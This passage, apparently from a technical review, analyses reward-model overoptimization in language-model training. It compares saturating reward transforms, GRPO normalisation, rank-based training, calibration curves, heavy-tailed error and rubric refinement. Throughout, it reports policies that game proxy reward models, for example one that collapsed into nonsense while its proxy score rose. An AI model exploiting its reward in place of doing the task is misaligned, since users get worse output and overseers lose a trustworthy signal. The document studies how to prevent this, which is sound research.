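| Moving clip | r, kept between μ − s and μ + s | upper and lower, moving | 0.0 | 3,096 | 1.26 |
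| LSC | log σ(z) | upper | 47.6 | 1,556 | 4.82 |
| Min-max rescaling | (r − r_min)/(r_max − r_min) | upper and lower, moving | 67.0 | 1,159 | 4.88 |
| PAR | σ(z), averaged over references | upper and lower, fixed | 70.8 | 1,207 | 5.06 |

The policy with a win rate of 0.1% had stopped functioning as an assistant. One raw-score policy, asked for slides about chip design in aerospace, wrote a string of phrases about "cosmic threads" and "celestial gardens". Changing the reward model instead of transforming its scores gave mixed results. Averaging the weights of five reward models raised the win rate to 60.7%, but policies trained with a reward model that had a separate output for length, or with one trained with extra regularisation, ended with a win rate of zero.

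These figures are from the end of the epoch. Fu and colleagues saved ten checkpoints per method and acknowledge that PAR did little to improve the best one. Training on the raw score produced a good policy before it produced a useless one, so stopping at the right moment would have kept much of the benefit. PAR's advantage is that the policy stays good for longer, as expected if PAR limits overoptimization.

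Separate two-epoch runs used an uncurved score with a fixed ceiling. Lower ceilings reduced the proxy score and improved the win rate, much as raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 did. Because a hard cap is linear except at the corner where it takes effect, this result is evidence that removing the reward for high scores helps.

The three most successful methods were also trained for a second epoch. The win rates of min-max rescaling and the averaged reward model fell during that epoch, while PAR's stayed high.

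### A straight line against a concave curve

Min-max rescaling is linear in the score at any given moment, so it is neutral towards spread, yet it finished 19 points above LSC, which penalises spread at every score. PAR did best, although it rewards spread below its reference. If aversion to spread were the main source of the gains, LSC should have done best. The ranking suggests at least that a reward with no curvature can do well for an epoch.

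Linear rescaling can help because dividing every score by a constant R has the same effect on the exact solution as multiplying the KL penalty coefficient β by R. Fu and colleagues don't report the range of their scores, but if it was 20 points, min-max rescaling at β = 0.005 would be equivalent to using the raw score at β = 0.1, the coefficient that improved the raw-score runs. With running standardisation, the policy failed just as it did on the raw score. This method is also linear, but it divides by one standard deviation instead of the whole range. If the standard deviation was three points, the equivalent coefficient would be only 0.015. Much of the difference between these methods may therefore come from the effective strength of the KL penalty.

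The moving clip failed even though it kept rewards within a window two standard deviations wide. Its ceiling depends on the running mean, so it rises with the policy's scores, and inside the window an extra point of score still adds a full point of reward. Min-max rescaling also has a moving ceiling, but a new record score widens the scale, so every point adds less reward. In effect, this strengthens the KL penalty as training reaches higher scores.

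The results from the second epoch, then, fit a bounded target reasonably well. With a range of 20 points, min-max rescaling pushes by 10 nats per point of score, however high the score. PAR's push is 50 nats per point at the reference, 10 at 2.9 points above it and 1.3 at 5 points above it. PAR pushes harder at first and much less later, which would explain why it continued to do well while min-max rescaling declined. Risk aversion could also have contributed, since PAR is concave above its reference.

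LSC's low position in the table is weaker evidence than it looks, for several reasons:

- Every method used the same KL coefficient. LSC's slope is close to 1 well below the reference, while PAR's is never more than a quarter, so the same coefficient restrains LSC less. The smallest value that Wang and colleagues used for LSC on a single score was about four times larger.
- LSC's reference was at the 85th percentile of the base model's scores, while PAR used ordinary base-model responses. If those scores are normal with a standard deviation of one, the most common score in the exact solution at β = 0.005 is 4.75 for LSC and about 3.9 for PAR, so LSC had the higher target.
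- LSC has no lower limit. A response ten points below the reference earns −10 under LSC and almost zero under PAR, so a few terrible responses can dominate an LSC update.
- The bounds of min-max rescaling move during training, so its success does not show what a fixed straight line would do.

LSC also nearly matched min-max rescaling on MT-Bench, scoring 4.82 overall against 4.88, and did slightly better on the second turn. The comparison shows that curvature is unnecessary for a large gain in one epoch, but not that it is harmful.

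Fu and colleagues' test of other S-shaped curves is more informative about position. They tried u = σ(3(z − 3)), a steeper sigmoid centred three points above the reference. This curve has the same bounds as PAR, but its slope at z = 3 is 0.75, about 17 times PAR's. Win rates were lower early in training, and overoptimization followed later. A bounded target should fail this way if it lies beyond the scores at which the reward model is reliable. The experiment also changed how the transform treats spread in scores, because the moved curve bends upwards everywhere below z = 3.

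Where the sigmoid is centred also mattered in a simpler comparison. An uncentred sigmoid, σ(r), did much worse than PAR with a single reference response, which did about as well as PAR with ten. This matches Wang and colleagues' result when they applied the log-sigmoid without a reference. The sigmoid apparently has to be centred separately for each prompt rather than at a common zero, though the reference can be imprecise.

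However, PAR is difficult to treat as a bounded target. In the exact solution, its push per point of score is σ(z)(1 − σ(z))/β. At β = 0.005, this does not fall to one nat per point, the push from the raw score with β = 1, until about z = 5.3. This calculation follows from Fu and colleagues' formula and coefficient, but they do not make it themselves. Their calibration plot suggests that the reward model becomes unreliable much earlier, at an estimated win probability of about 0.8, or z = 1.4. If PAR's runs had reached the exact solution, its target would have been too high to protect them. Its success probably depended on the runs stopping well short of that solution.

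### Flatter rewards slow training

Training on a flat reward is slow even if the reward is accurate. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied how quickly a policy improves under policy-gradient training, the family of algorithms that includes PPO and GRPO. They proved that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

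(variance of the reward)^(−1/3),

where the variance is taken over the starting policy's responses to each prompt and averaged over prompts. If the policy's likely responses all earn nearly the same reward, the gradient is small and training hardly moves. An eightfold drop in variance doubles this minimum time. The actual slowdown could be greater.

Saturation reduces this variance. If a policy's centred scores are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the raw reward has a variance of 1 and PAR's has a variance of 0.043. If training then raises the mean to 3 without changing the spread, the raw variance stays at 1 but PAR's falls to 0.005, so the signal weakens as the policy improves.

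One experiment comes close to testing this directly. Razin and colleagues trained the language model Pythia-2.8B and treated a high-quality reward model as the true measure of quality. They then made a compressed version of that reward, which ranked all responses in the same order but gave them closer scores. On a common scale, the compressed version had a variance of 0.11, compared with 0.26 for the original and 0.31 to 0.63 for five learned proxies. True quality rose more slowly with the compressed version than with the proxies, even though the proxies ranked only 59% to 66% of the starting policy's response pairs correctly.

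Across the five proxies and the compressed reward, the gain in true quality after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the starting policy's own responses. Both correlations are based on only six points, and the compressed reward strongly affects the accuracy correlation. Accuracy mattered more in longer runs, because the proxies' gains in true quality levelled off sooner and could reverse.

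A saturating transform might therefore limit overoptimization just by delaying it. A run of fixed length would end before the policy reached the scores where the proxy fails, but a longer run would eventually reach them. Fu and colleagues describe PAR as delaying the problem, and their second epoch shows only that the delay lasts longer than two passes through the data. Delaying overoptimization and setting a bounded target differ partly in degree, since both effects come from the small slope at high scores. But a bounded target is a property of the exact solution and should hold however long training lasts.

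Delay is a less convincing explanation for the LSC results. Wang and colleagues trained until they judged the policies to have converged and compared them at equal KL divergence, so the raw-score policies had not simply moved farther from the starting policy.

### Critic stability as a third explanation

PPO trains a critic alongside the policy to predict how much reward a partly written response will earn, and reinforces choices that turn out better than predicted. When the critic predicts badly, those comparisons become noisy and the policy can change sharply in a bad direction. Fu and colleagues argue that a bounded reward makes the critic's task easier than large raw scores do.

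The critic's loss curve is much steadier under PAR. But the loss is a squared error, so if rewards are ten times smaller, the loss is a hundred times smaller even when the predictions are no better relative to the rewards. Comparing the share of the variation in reward that each critic explained would be more informative.

The paper's theoretical guarantee does not help much either. It bounds the variance of the return, the discounted sum of rewards from a given token to the end of the response. If every token's reward lies between −1 and 1 and the discount factor is γ, that variance is at most 1/(1 − γ)². The experiments used γ = 0.999, which makes the bound one million. This allows a standard deviation of 1,000, even though PAR's reward never exceeds 1. A tighter limit follows from the fact that PAR gives its reward only once, at the last token, since any quantity between zero and one has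 a variance of at most a quarter. The KL penalty adds a little to this. But min-max rescaling satisfies the same limit, so the limit can't explain why PAR alone held up in the second epoch.

Better evidence comes from a second set of runs on Anthropic's helpfulness data, with four base models and several algorithms. Like PPO, advantage actor-critic (A2C) uses a critic, but it does not limit the size of policy updates. GRPO has no critic. The figures are win rates against the base model, with GPT-5-nano as the judge.

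| Base model | PPO | A2C | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | raw declines after about 10,000 steps; PAR keeps improving | raw falls to 0.40; PAR stays near 0.74 | both stable |
| Gemma2-9B | raw falls to zero; PAR stable | raw falls from about 0.5 to zero; PAR improves modestly | both decline slightly late in training |
| Llama3.1-8B | raw collapses; PAR stays above 0.6 | both stable | raw ends near 0.52; PAR near 0.62 |
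| Qwen3-4B | both improve gradually | both stable with little gain | raw ends near 0.84; PAR near 0.81 |

Overoptimization doesn't fully explain some of the failures. With A2C on Gemma2-2B, the raw-score policy first overoptimized, as its proxy score rose from about 4.5 to 5.5 while its win rate fell. The proxy score then dropped to about 1.7. A policy that is exploiting a reward model should not lose proxy score, so the optimizer had broken down by then. The same happened with PPO on Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B. PAR might have prevented these collapses just by making rewards smaller and steadier, without any role for risk aversion or a bounded target.

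Critic stability cannot fully explain these results, though. Running standardisation gives the critic rewards of moderate size, yet the policy still failed. The sigmoid centred three points above the reference keeps rewards between zero and one, and overoptimization still followed. On Llama3.1-8B, raw-score training collapsed under PPO but not under A2C, although both use a critic. PAR also kept some advantage on that model under GRPO, which has no critic. With 256 test prompts, that advantage of 0.10 is a little over twice its sampling error, and the gap of 0.03 in the other direction on Qwen3-4B is within sampling error.

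Fu and colleagues also checked the judge, GPT-5-nano, on 200 comparisons between PAR policies and the base model. Two co-authors preferred the PAR response 70.0% and 71.5% of the time, close to the judge's 68.5%, and each agreed with the judge on about three quarters of the examples. This supports the judge's overall win rates, but the check included no raw-score policies.

### What GRPO does to a flattened reward

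The weaker results under GRPO may not support the critic explanation, because GRPO also interferes with the transform. It divides by the group's standard deviation, which enlarges the differences that saturation has just shrunk. The table shows the effect on each response's advantage, which determines how strongly training reinforces that response.

| Centred scores in the group | Reward | After subtracting the mean | After dividing by the standard deviation |
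|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 5, 6 | raw | −1, 0, 1 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
| 4, 5, 6 | PAR | −0.009, 0.002, 0.007 | −1.36, 0.36, 1.00 |
| −2, 4, 6 | raw | −4.67, 1.33, 3.33 | −1.37, 0.39, 0.98 |
| −2, 4, 6 | PAR | −0.58, 0.28, 0.30 | −1.41, 0.69, 0.73 |

In the group scoring 4, 5 and 6, PAR makes the top response's advantage about 150 times smaller before GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. The division restores most of it, to 1.00, compared with 1.22 for the raw score. In the group with one poor response, that response keeps the standard deviation large, so the other two stay nearly tied after the division. PAR should therefore restrain GRPO early in training, when groups still contain poor responses, and largely stop doing so once every response is well above the reference. These figures apply GRPO's formula to invented scores, and Fu and colleagues do not analyse how PAR and GRPO interact.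 Their Llama3.1-8B run is at least consistent with this prediction, since proxy score and win rate diverged under PAR too, though less severely.

*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that centring and standardising rewards cancels only shifts and changes of scale, so a non-linear transform still has an effect, though an altered one. But *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with just two responses, normalisation keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards.

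This lets the GRPO runs partly distinguish risk aversion from a bounded target. Like GRPO's normalization, the Arrow-Pratt measure of risk aversion ignores shifts and changes of scale. So for a single prompt and a reasonably large group, GRPO preserves the curve's risk aversion but discards the small absolute slope that makes it a target. If risk aversion within prompts produced PAR's benefits, they should largely have survived the switch to GRPO. They mostly shrank, which counts against risk aversion. The evidence is not strong, because the groups had only five responses and raw-score training was more stable under GRPO, so PAR had less damage to prevent.

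The missing experiment would test PAR with a version of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. This version has no critic but preserves the size of reward differences. The bounded target would be the better explanation if PAR's full advantage returned, and the critic would be the better explanation if the advantage stayed small.

Work on other rewards shows that dividing by the standard deviation can matter a great deal. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), by the independent researcher Yu Wang, describes language-model agents that earned a large reward for completing a task and a small one for predicting what they would observe next. The small rewards could add at most 0.1 to an episode's total, against 10 for success. But when every attempt in a group failed, they supplied most of the variation, and the division scaled them up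 to full strength. Reducing their coefficient tenfold did not change the outcome. In a simulated household, the agents learned to predict perfectly but stopped completing tasks, with success rates of 0% or 1%. Removing only the division brought performance back to the level of agents trained without the prediction reward. Wang presents this as a refinement of the claim by Fu and colleagues that rewards should be bounded, since bounding the reward does not bound the advantage.

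*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each score from a learned reward model as true usefulness plus random error. When the responses to a prompt are similarly useful, their scores differ mostly because of error, and the division gives that error as much influence as a real difference on another prompt. Removing the division raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate from 48.7% to 52.6% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a Bradley-Terry-style reward. It had little effect on mathematics problems, where the reward was an exact check of the answer.

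Three other papers also find problems with GRPO's usual normalisation, which divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) observes that this gives groups with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 and of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 similar advantages, and reports faster improvement and higher peak rewards without the division. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for reasoning, found that removing the division made training more stable when rewards were tightly clustered. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that normalised updates get noisier on prompts whose rewards vary little. A saturating transform clusters rewards on purpose, so using one with this normalisation risks noisier updates and less stable training.

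PPO is partly affected too. The implementation used by Fu and colleagues also normalises advantages, but within each training batch. If a batch includes responses on the steep part of the curve, those on the flat part still get only a weak push. If nearly the whole batch is on the flat part, normalisation makes the push stronger again. This could gradually weaken PAR's target in a long PPO run, though there was no sign of this over two epochs.

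### Training on ranks alone

Group Ordinal Policy Optimization (GOPO) takes the opposite approach to saturation. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) argue in *GOPO* that a reward model trained on comparisons is good at ordering responses but not at measuring the distance between them, so they discard the distances. Within each group, the best response gets an advantage of 2, the worst gets −2, and the rest are evenly spaced between them. A strictly increasing transform doesn't change the order, so training would be identical with the raw score, LSC or PAR. For example, three responses at z = 4, 5 and 6 get advantages of −2, 0 and 2 with any of them.

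GOPO did better than GRPO in most comparisons, though it should have done badly if good results required the push to fade at high scores. Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, sampling eight responses per prompt, and had GPT-5 compare the two methods' policies after equal numbers of steps. For the largest model, GOPO won between 52% and 61% of comparisons on summarisation, and between 46% and 59% on open-ended chat. It reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps.

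The work on reward variance would predict this speed, because ranking keeps the differences between responses from shrinking. With eight responses per group, the random part of GOPO's gradient has an average squared size 1.7 times that of GRPO's, according to the formula Choi and colleagues derive. KL divergence from the base model also grows faster under GOPO. After the same number of steps, the GOPO policy has therefore moved farther than the GRPO policy, so the published win rates can't show whether GOPO would still lead at equal divergence.

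The experiments also don't show how the ranking method behaves under overoptimization. The comparison method, GRPO, had its own normalisation and no saturating transform. The win rates compare the two policies only with each other, so both could get worse and the win rates would not show it. Ranking limits the influence of a single very high score, since an exploit that scores 20 gets the same advantage as the top response in any other group. But every group without ties has a top response, however high all its scores are, so training keeps rewarding the policy for raising them.

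## What the chosen curve assumes about reward-model error

GOPO discards the distances between scores, while training on the raw score gives every point the same value. LSC and PAR lie between these extremes. Whether either suits a particular reward model depends on how true quality changes as the score rises, which the calibration curve g describes.

### The best transform is the calibration curve

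Suppose a designer wants the highest true quality after paying the KL penalty, E[V] − β · KL(π ‖ π0), but the policy can respond only to the score. Every policy within reach then has the form

π(y) = π0(y) · w(r(y)),

where w multiplies all responses with the same score by the same factor. As in the exact solution, the expected true quality of such a policy is the average of g over the scores it obtains. The designer's aim is therefore to maximise

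E[g(r)] − β · KL(π ‖ π0).

This is the training objective with u = g. Its exact solution is proportional to π0(y) · exp(g(r(y))/β), and any other policy of this form scores lower by β times its KL divergence from that solution. The best transform is therefore g, up to an additive constant.

If g(r) = r − 0.25r² in the earlier Gaussian comparison at 0.60 nats, the quadratic transform equals g and gives an average quality of 0.625, compared with 0.544 for the raw score.

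Choosing a curve therefore means assuming how fast true quality levels off as the score rises. The raw score is right if every point adds the same quality. A hard cap is right if quality rises linearly up to c and, on average, no further. LSC implies that well above the reference score, each additional point adds about 37% as much quality as the point before it. PAR implies the same, and also that very poor and poor responses are almost equally bad.

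Such a claim can be right even if the reward model has no error. If quality means the probability that a person would prefer the response to one from the base model, and the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that probability correctly, then g is σ(z) for a single reference and PAR is the best transform. If quality means the logarithm of that probability, the best transform is LSC. To isolate the effect of error, the next two cases measure quality in the same units as the score.

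### Normal error justifies no bend

Let the score be r = V + X, where the error X is independent of true quality V and both follow normal distributions with mean zero. Among responses that score s, the average quality is

g(s) = s · var(V) / (var(V) + var(X)).

If true quality and reward-model error are independent and normally distributed, expected quality is a straight-line function of the score r, however large the error. If the error varies as much as quality does, the slope is one half, so the best transform is r/2, which has the same effect as doubling β on the raw score. This kind of noise justifies a stronger KL penalty but not a saturating curve.

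Independence has a further consequence. The factor exp(r/β) splits into exp(V/β) · exp(X/β), so the exact solution raises true quality just as much as training on V directly would. The error costs extra divergence, because training also raises X, but it doesn't make quality fall. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, conclude that if neither V nor X has a heavy tail and V has no upper limit, true quality grows without limit as β approaches zero. (Strictly, the tails must fall faster than any exponential, as normal tails do. Otherwise Z is infinite at small β and there is no exact solution.)

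Finite training data impose a different limit. Aouad and colleagues model quality as normal with standard deviation s and prove that no policy informed by M comparisons can improve on the base model by more than

s · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where K is the KL divergence and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons include at most 2M responses and carry no information about the rest. With 300,000 comparisons and p at 1%, divergence beyond 8.7 nats cannot raise this ceiling. In their experiments, growth with √log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gain. This limit suggests stopping at a KL budget that grows with the data, and it doesn't single out a score at which the reward should flatten.

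Independence is a strong assumption, and it isn't enough for the error to average zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which V is normal with variance 1. The error is normal with variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise, so the score is exact for the best responses and noisy for ordinary ones. Since exact scores of 4 are very rare, almost every response scoring 4 is an ordinary one with a large positive error. Working out g from these assumptions gives a peak of 0.91 near a score of 1.7 and a fall to 0.29 near 4. Kwa and colleagues state that average quality returns to zero at extreme scores. The limit is actually 1, since ordinary responses near the top of their range need a slightly smaller error to reach a given score, but the drop between scores of 1.7 and 4 is still large.

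### Heavy-tailed error

A distribution has a heavy upper tail if the chance of exceeding t eventually falls more slowly than any exponential in t. Power laws are the standard example. Suppose a fraction t⁻³ of the base model's responses score above t, for every t ≥ 1. A policy could behave like the base model but draw one response in 100,000 from those scoring above a million. Those responses average 1.5 million, so they add about 15 points to the average score. The policy's KL divergence from the base model is only 0.0003 nats.

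Kwa and colleagues prove that if the score is heavy-tailed, then for any target average score and any positive KL divergence from the reference policy, however small, some policy reaches that average within that divergence. If true quality has a light tail, such a small change in the policy barely changes it. They call this failure catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. In the exact solution, the normalising number Z is infinite at every β, so the KL penalty no longer determines a best policy.

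Heavy-tailed error also changes the shape of g. The table compares two independent errors, each with variance 3, when true quality is normal with variance 1. The heavy-tailed error follows a Student t-distribution with three degrees of freedom.

| Score | g with normal error | g with heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 0.83 |
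| 10 | 2.50 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 5.00 | 0.20 |

A response that scores 3 is usually good, with a small error raising its score. A score of 20 almost certainly comes from a huge error on an ordinary response, so at very high scores average quality falls back towards the base model's average of zero.

An increasing transform cannot follow g where g falls. The best one follows g up to a score c and is flat above it, where c is the score at which g equals the average quality of all base-model responses scoring higher. Above c, quality is first better than that average and then worse. An increasing transform gives at least as much weight to the worse part as to the better part, so it cannot do better than a flat one there. In this example c is about 2.5, so the transform should saturate before g peaks at a little above 3.

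Preventing catastrophic Goodhart takes less than the best transform. If the values of u span a range of width B, its average can rise by at most

B · √(KL/2).

If a reward's values span a range of width B, its average can differ between two policies by at most B times their total variation distance, which Pinsker's inequality limits to √(KL/2). *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) uses the same inequality to limit how far a policy can increase an evaluator's errors. For PAR, B is 1, so the policy that gained 15 points of raw score at a KL of 0.0003 nats could gain at most 0.012 in PAR reward. LSC has no lower bound, but its upper bound is enough to keep Z finite at every β.

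A transform can prevent this failure without an upper bound, though. If r follows the power law above, the chance that log r exceeds x is e^(−3x), which is a light tail, and the same policy gains only about 0.00014 in average reward. A milder curve such as √r is also risk averse everywhere, but its tail is still a power law, so the failure remains. At small divergences, the result depends on how much the transform shortens the tail, not on whether it is concave or bounded. The bound becomes important when β is small. With log r, the exact solution multiplies the odds by r^(1/β), and Z is infinite once β is one third or less.

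The transform must act on each response. Kwa and colleagues find that applying a bounded function to the policy's average score gives no protection. Once the average is high enough to saturate the function, the only way to improve the objective is to reduce the divergence from the base model, so the best policies rely on rare, extreme scores and otherwise copy the base model. A threshold on the average, as in the experiments of Moskovitz and colleagues, would have the same weakness with a heavy-tailed proxy, although both proxies in those experiments had fixed ranges.

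Reward models in use may not have heavy-tailed error. Kwa and colleagues sampled 16,000 short texts from Llama 7B-chat and scored them with Starling 7B-alpha, a reward model that had done reasonably well on a public benchmark. The scores were roughly normally distributed, though results on random strings of tokens were less clear. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores, but using the best one in 1% of responses would have raised the average by only about 0.02 points, with a KL divergence of 13 nats from the original model. They therefore attribute the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues observed mainly to dependence between error and quality, but allow that a better search might find heavier tails.

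Kwa and colleagues also warn against making a reward bounded when the true reward isn't. Financial returns have heavy tails, so a trading system trained on clipped profits would get no extra reward for very large gains and no extra penalty for very large losses. The calibration curve g keeps rising in that range, so the cap would cause the error.

### When the highest scores are wrong

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, study how the location of errors affects training. They measure true quality by rank, so it is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the base model's responses, and a policy's average quality is its win rate against the base model. The proxy assigns the same set of values, but perhaps to the wrong responses. Under these assumptions the KL divergence depends only on β, whatever mistakes the proxy makes, and the win rate is

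∫ g(s) · e^(s/β) ds / ∫ e^(s/β) ds, with both integrals from 0 to 1.

(Their formula uses the inverse of the map from quality to score, which is g when each score corresponds to one level of quality.) The top of the score range matters most because the weight is e^(s/β). At β = 0.1, a score of 1 counts 2.7 times as much as a score of 0.9 and 22,000 times as much as a score of 0.

Zhang and colleagues computed the win rate for several patterns of error. When the proxy reversed the order of the top responses, training looked fine at small divergences and got worse at larger ones. When the proxy ranked only the top 10% correctly, the win rate still approached the best possible curve at moderate divergences. When it ranked the top 40% correctly, the win rate was nearly optimal even with the worst possible ordering of the rest.

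They don't consider capped scores, but the limit as β goes to zero is easy to work out. Suppose the proxy reverses the top fraction c. Training on the raw score ends at the response with the highest score, whose true quality is 1 − c. A cap at 1 − c keeps the whole top fraction in its base proportions, with an average quality of 1 − c/2, so the cap gains c/2. If the proxy orders the top fraction correctly, training on the raw score reaches a win rate of 1 and the cap loses c/2.

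| Training, with c = 0.1 | KL in nats | Win rate if the top tenth is in the right order | Win rate if its order is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 2.3 | 0.963 | 0.925 |
| Raw score, β going to zero | no limit | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Cap at 0.9, β going to zero | 2.3 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

If a designer believes the order is either right or reversed, the cap does better in expectation in the limit when reversal is more likely than not. At equal divergence, it does better once the probability of reversal exceeds about 35%, because raw-score training hasn't yet produced the full benefit of a correct ranking. If the scores in the top tenth carry no information, both methods end at 0.95, but the cap gets there with less divergence.

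The stakes here are small because the model only reorders responses within the top tenth, where even the worst beats 90% of the base model's output. The cap is far more valuable when an exploit brings a terrible response to the top, as in Gans's example.

### Capping the top or repairing it

Capping the reward means accepting that the reward model can't rank the best responses. The alternative is to improve the ranking, which Zhang and colleagues did with rubrics, lists of weighted yes-or-no criteria for each prompt. A language model checked which criteria a response met, and the reward was the share of the total weight those criteria carried.

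Their method has GPT-4.1 identify what distinguishes two strong responses, then adds or rewrites criteria accordingly. In one medical example, two answers both scored 18 out of 20. The tie worked like a hard cap, since the reward favored neither answer. A new criterion then required urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, and only one answer mentioned imaging. With this and other changes, the scores became 25 and 22 out of 27.

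The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 5,000 medical prompts with GRPO. "Good" pairs came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, "great" pairs from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, and diverse pairs from 16 leading models. GPT-4.1 judged the results against Qwen3-8B. HealthBench is a separate medical benchmark with criteria from experts. The accuracy columns show how often the rubric's ranking matched GPT-4.1's preference, counting ties as errors.

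| Rubric | Accuracy on stronger responses (%) | Accuracy on weaker responses (%) | Win rate (%) | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 40.3 | 66.2 | 21.7 | 0.300 |
| One good pair | 42.2 | 67.9 | 22.4 | 0.291 |
| One great pair | 45.8 | 66.7 | 26.5 | 0.316 |
| Four great pairs | 49.2 | 68.9 | 31.4 | 0.335 |
| Four great and diverse pairs | 47.9 | 69.8 | 34.4 | 0.351 |

The comparison between one good pair and one great pair supports the theory best. The great pair gave higher accuracy on strong responses and lower accuracy on weak ones, and the policy trained on it did better. The last row fits the theory less well, because its accuracy on strong responses was lower than with four great pairs and the policy still improved. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates, so the HealthBench gains are more convincing evidence than the win rates.

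In longer runs, policies trained on the initial rubrics or on one refinement peaked early and then declined quickly. With several diverse refinements, the decline came much later. All these rewards lie between 0 and 1, so an upper bound alone did not prevent overoptimization, and the bound has to lie where the score still tracks quality.

Errors are harder to repair in an ordinary reward model. When Zhang and colleagues trained a Bradley-Terry model on responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the resulting policy had a win rate of 22.4%, compared with 26.8% when they trained the reward model on the base policy's own responses. Training on both sets raised the win rate to 30.7% but left the HealthBench score unchanged at 0.303. They suspect that the reward model learned superficial features of the stronger responses.

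None of this work compares a refined rubric with a capped one. The two methods can also be combined, because if refining the rubric moves the downturn in g to a higher score, the cap can be raised too.

### Where one reward model lost track of quality

The calibration plot from Fu and colleagues is the most direct evidence on where PAR should saturate. Across the reward-shaping methods, the win rate according to DeepSeek-V3 rose with the reward model's estimated win probability until the estimate reached about 0.8. Above that, the win rate did not follow the estimate reliably.

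If quality means win rate, this plot suggests a transform that follows σ(z) up to about 0.8 and then stays flat, whereas PAR keeps rising toward 1. At Fu and colleagues' KL coefficient of 0.005, that extra 0.2 of reward can change the log-odds by up to 40 in the exact solution. Fu and colleagues do not settle how quickly the reward should rise and saturate.

The plotted responses come from trained policies and many prompts, whereas g describes the base model's responses to a single prompt. The plot therefore isn't quite a measurement of g, and part of the decline at the top may reflect what those policies learned.

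A designer could measure g more directly by sampling many responses from the base model, sorting them by score and having people judge some at each level. Choosing responses by score alone doesn't change the average quality at a given score, so finding rare high scores takes more samples but no more human judgements. The method fails for scores the base model never reaches in a sample of practical size, and long training may eventually produce such scores.

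### Errors that a single curve cannot correct

A saturating transform addresses errors at high, rare scores. Wahi gives an example with five possible outputs and two proxies that err in different places.

| Output | Base probability | True quality | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
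| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The base model's average quality is 0.31. Proxy A overrates the two rarest outputs. Training on this proxy raises average quality to 0.67, then lowers it to 0.40 by the time β reaches 0.05. A cap at 0.80 solves most of this problem. As β goes to zero, the cap leaves outputs c, d and e in their base proportions, with an average quality of 0.79.

Proxy B gives its highest score to output a, which is worthless and is the base model's most common output. Wahi finds that quality gets worse from the start of training. A cap at 0.85 doesn't help, since it keeps outputs a and c in their base proportions and gives an average quality of 0.22. The best increasing transform only eliminates output e, which raises quality from 0.3085 to 0.3096. A transform that rewards a proxy score of 0.85 more than one of 0.90 could reach a quality of 0.90, but only if the designer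 already knew that the proxy overrates output a.

Differences between prompts cause a similar difficulty. Suppose the proxy orders the top fraction c correctly on half of the prompts and reverses it on the other half. As β goes to zero, raw-score training and a cap on every prompt both give an average win rate of 1 − c/2. Using the cap only where the order is wrong would give 1 − c/4. With c = 0.2, this would raise the average win rate from 0.90 to 0.95. Subtracting a reference score for each prompt aligns the base model's scores across prompts but doesn't identify the prompts where the top scores are misleading.

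The curve can also become outdated, because gradient training can change the mix of responses at a given score. If the model learned to pad its responses generally, and this cut the share of sound responses at some score from 70% to 20%, a transform fitted to the original g would reward responses at that score far too much.

The inequality Wahi uses limits this kind of change because it applies to any policy, including one that alters the mix of responses at a given score. If the proxy's errors span a range of width 1, the average error can increase by at most 0.1 at a divergence of 0.02 nats. At 2 nats the limit is 1, the full width of the range, so the inequality no longer constrains the error. Training runs that reach several nats therefore need new measurements of g during training.

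### Aversion to reward-model uncertainty

Disagreement between several reward models can reveal a doubtful score, but a transform of a single score can't. Suppose five models score two responses. The first gets centred scores of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 11, and the second gets 2.5 from every model. The models disagree about the first response, but it has the higher average, 3.

| LSC reward | Disputed response | Agreed response |
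|---|---|---|
| Average the scores, then transform | −0.049 | −0.079 |
| Transform each score, then average | −0.251 | −0.079 |

Averaging the scores before transforming them discards the disagreement, so the disputed response wins. Transforming each score first limits how much the single score of 11 can contribute, so the agreed response wins. As with spread in sampled scores, the penalty for disagreement depends on the transform's curvature. LSC therefore barely penalises small disagreements far above its reference, and PAR rewards small disagreements below its reference.

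In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of reward-model ensembles for language models, without a saturating transform. They trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Taking the mean isn't conservative, since one badly wrong model can still raise it. They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the measure of true quality. Their main proxy reward models had 44 million parameters, and in some experiments they mislabelled 25% of the comparisons to imitate disagreement between annotators.

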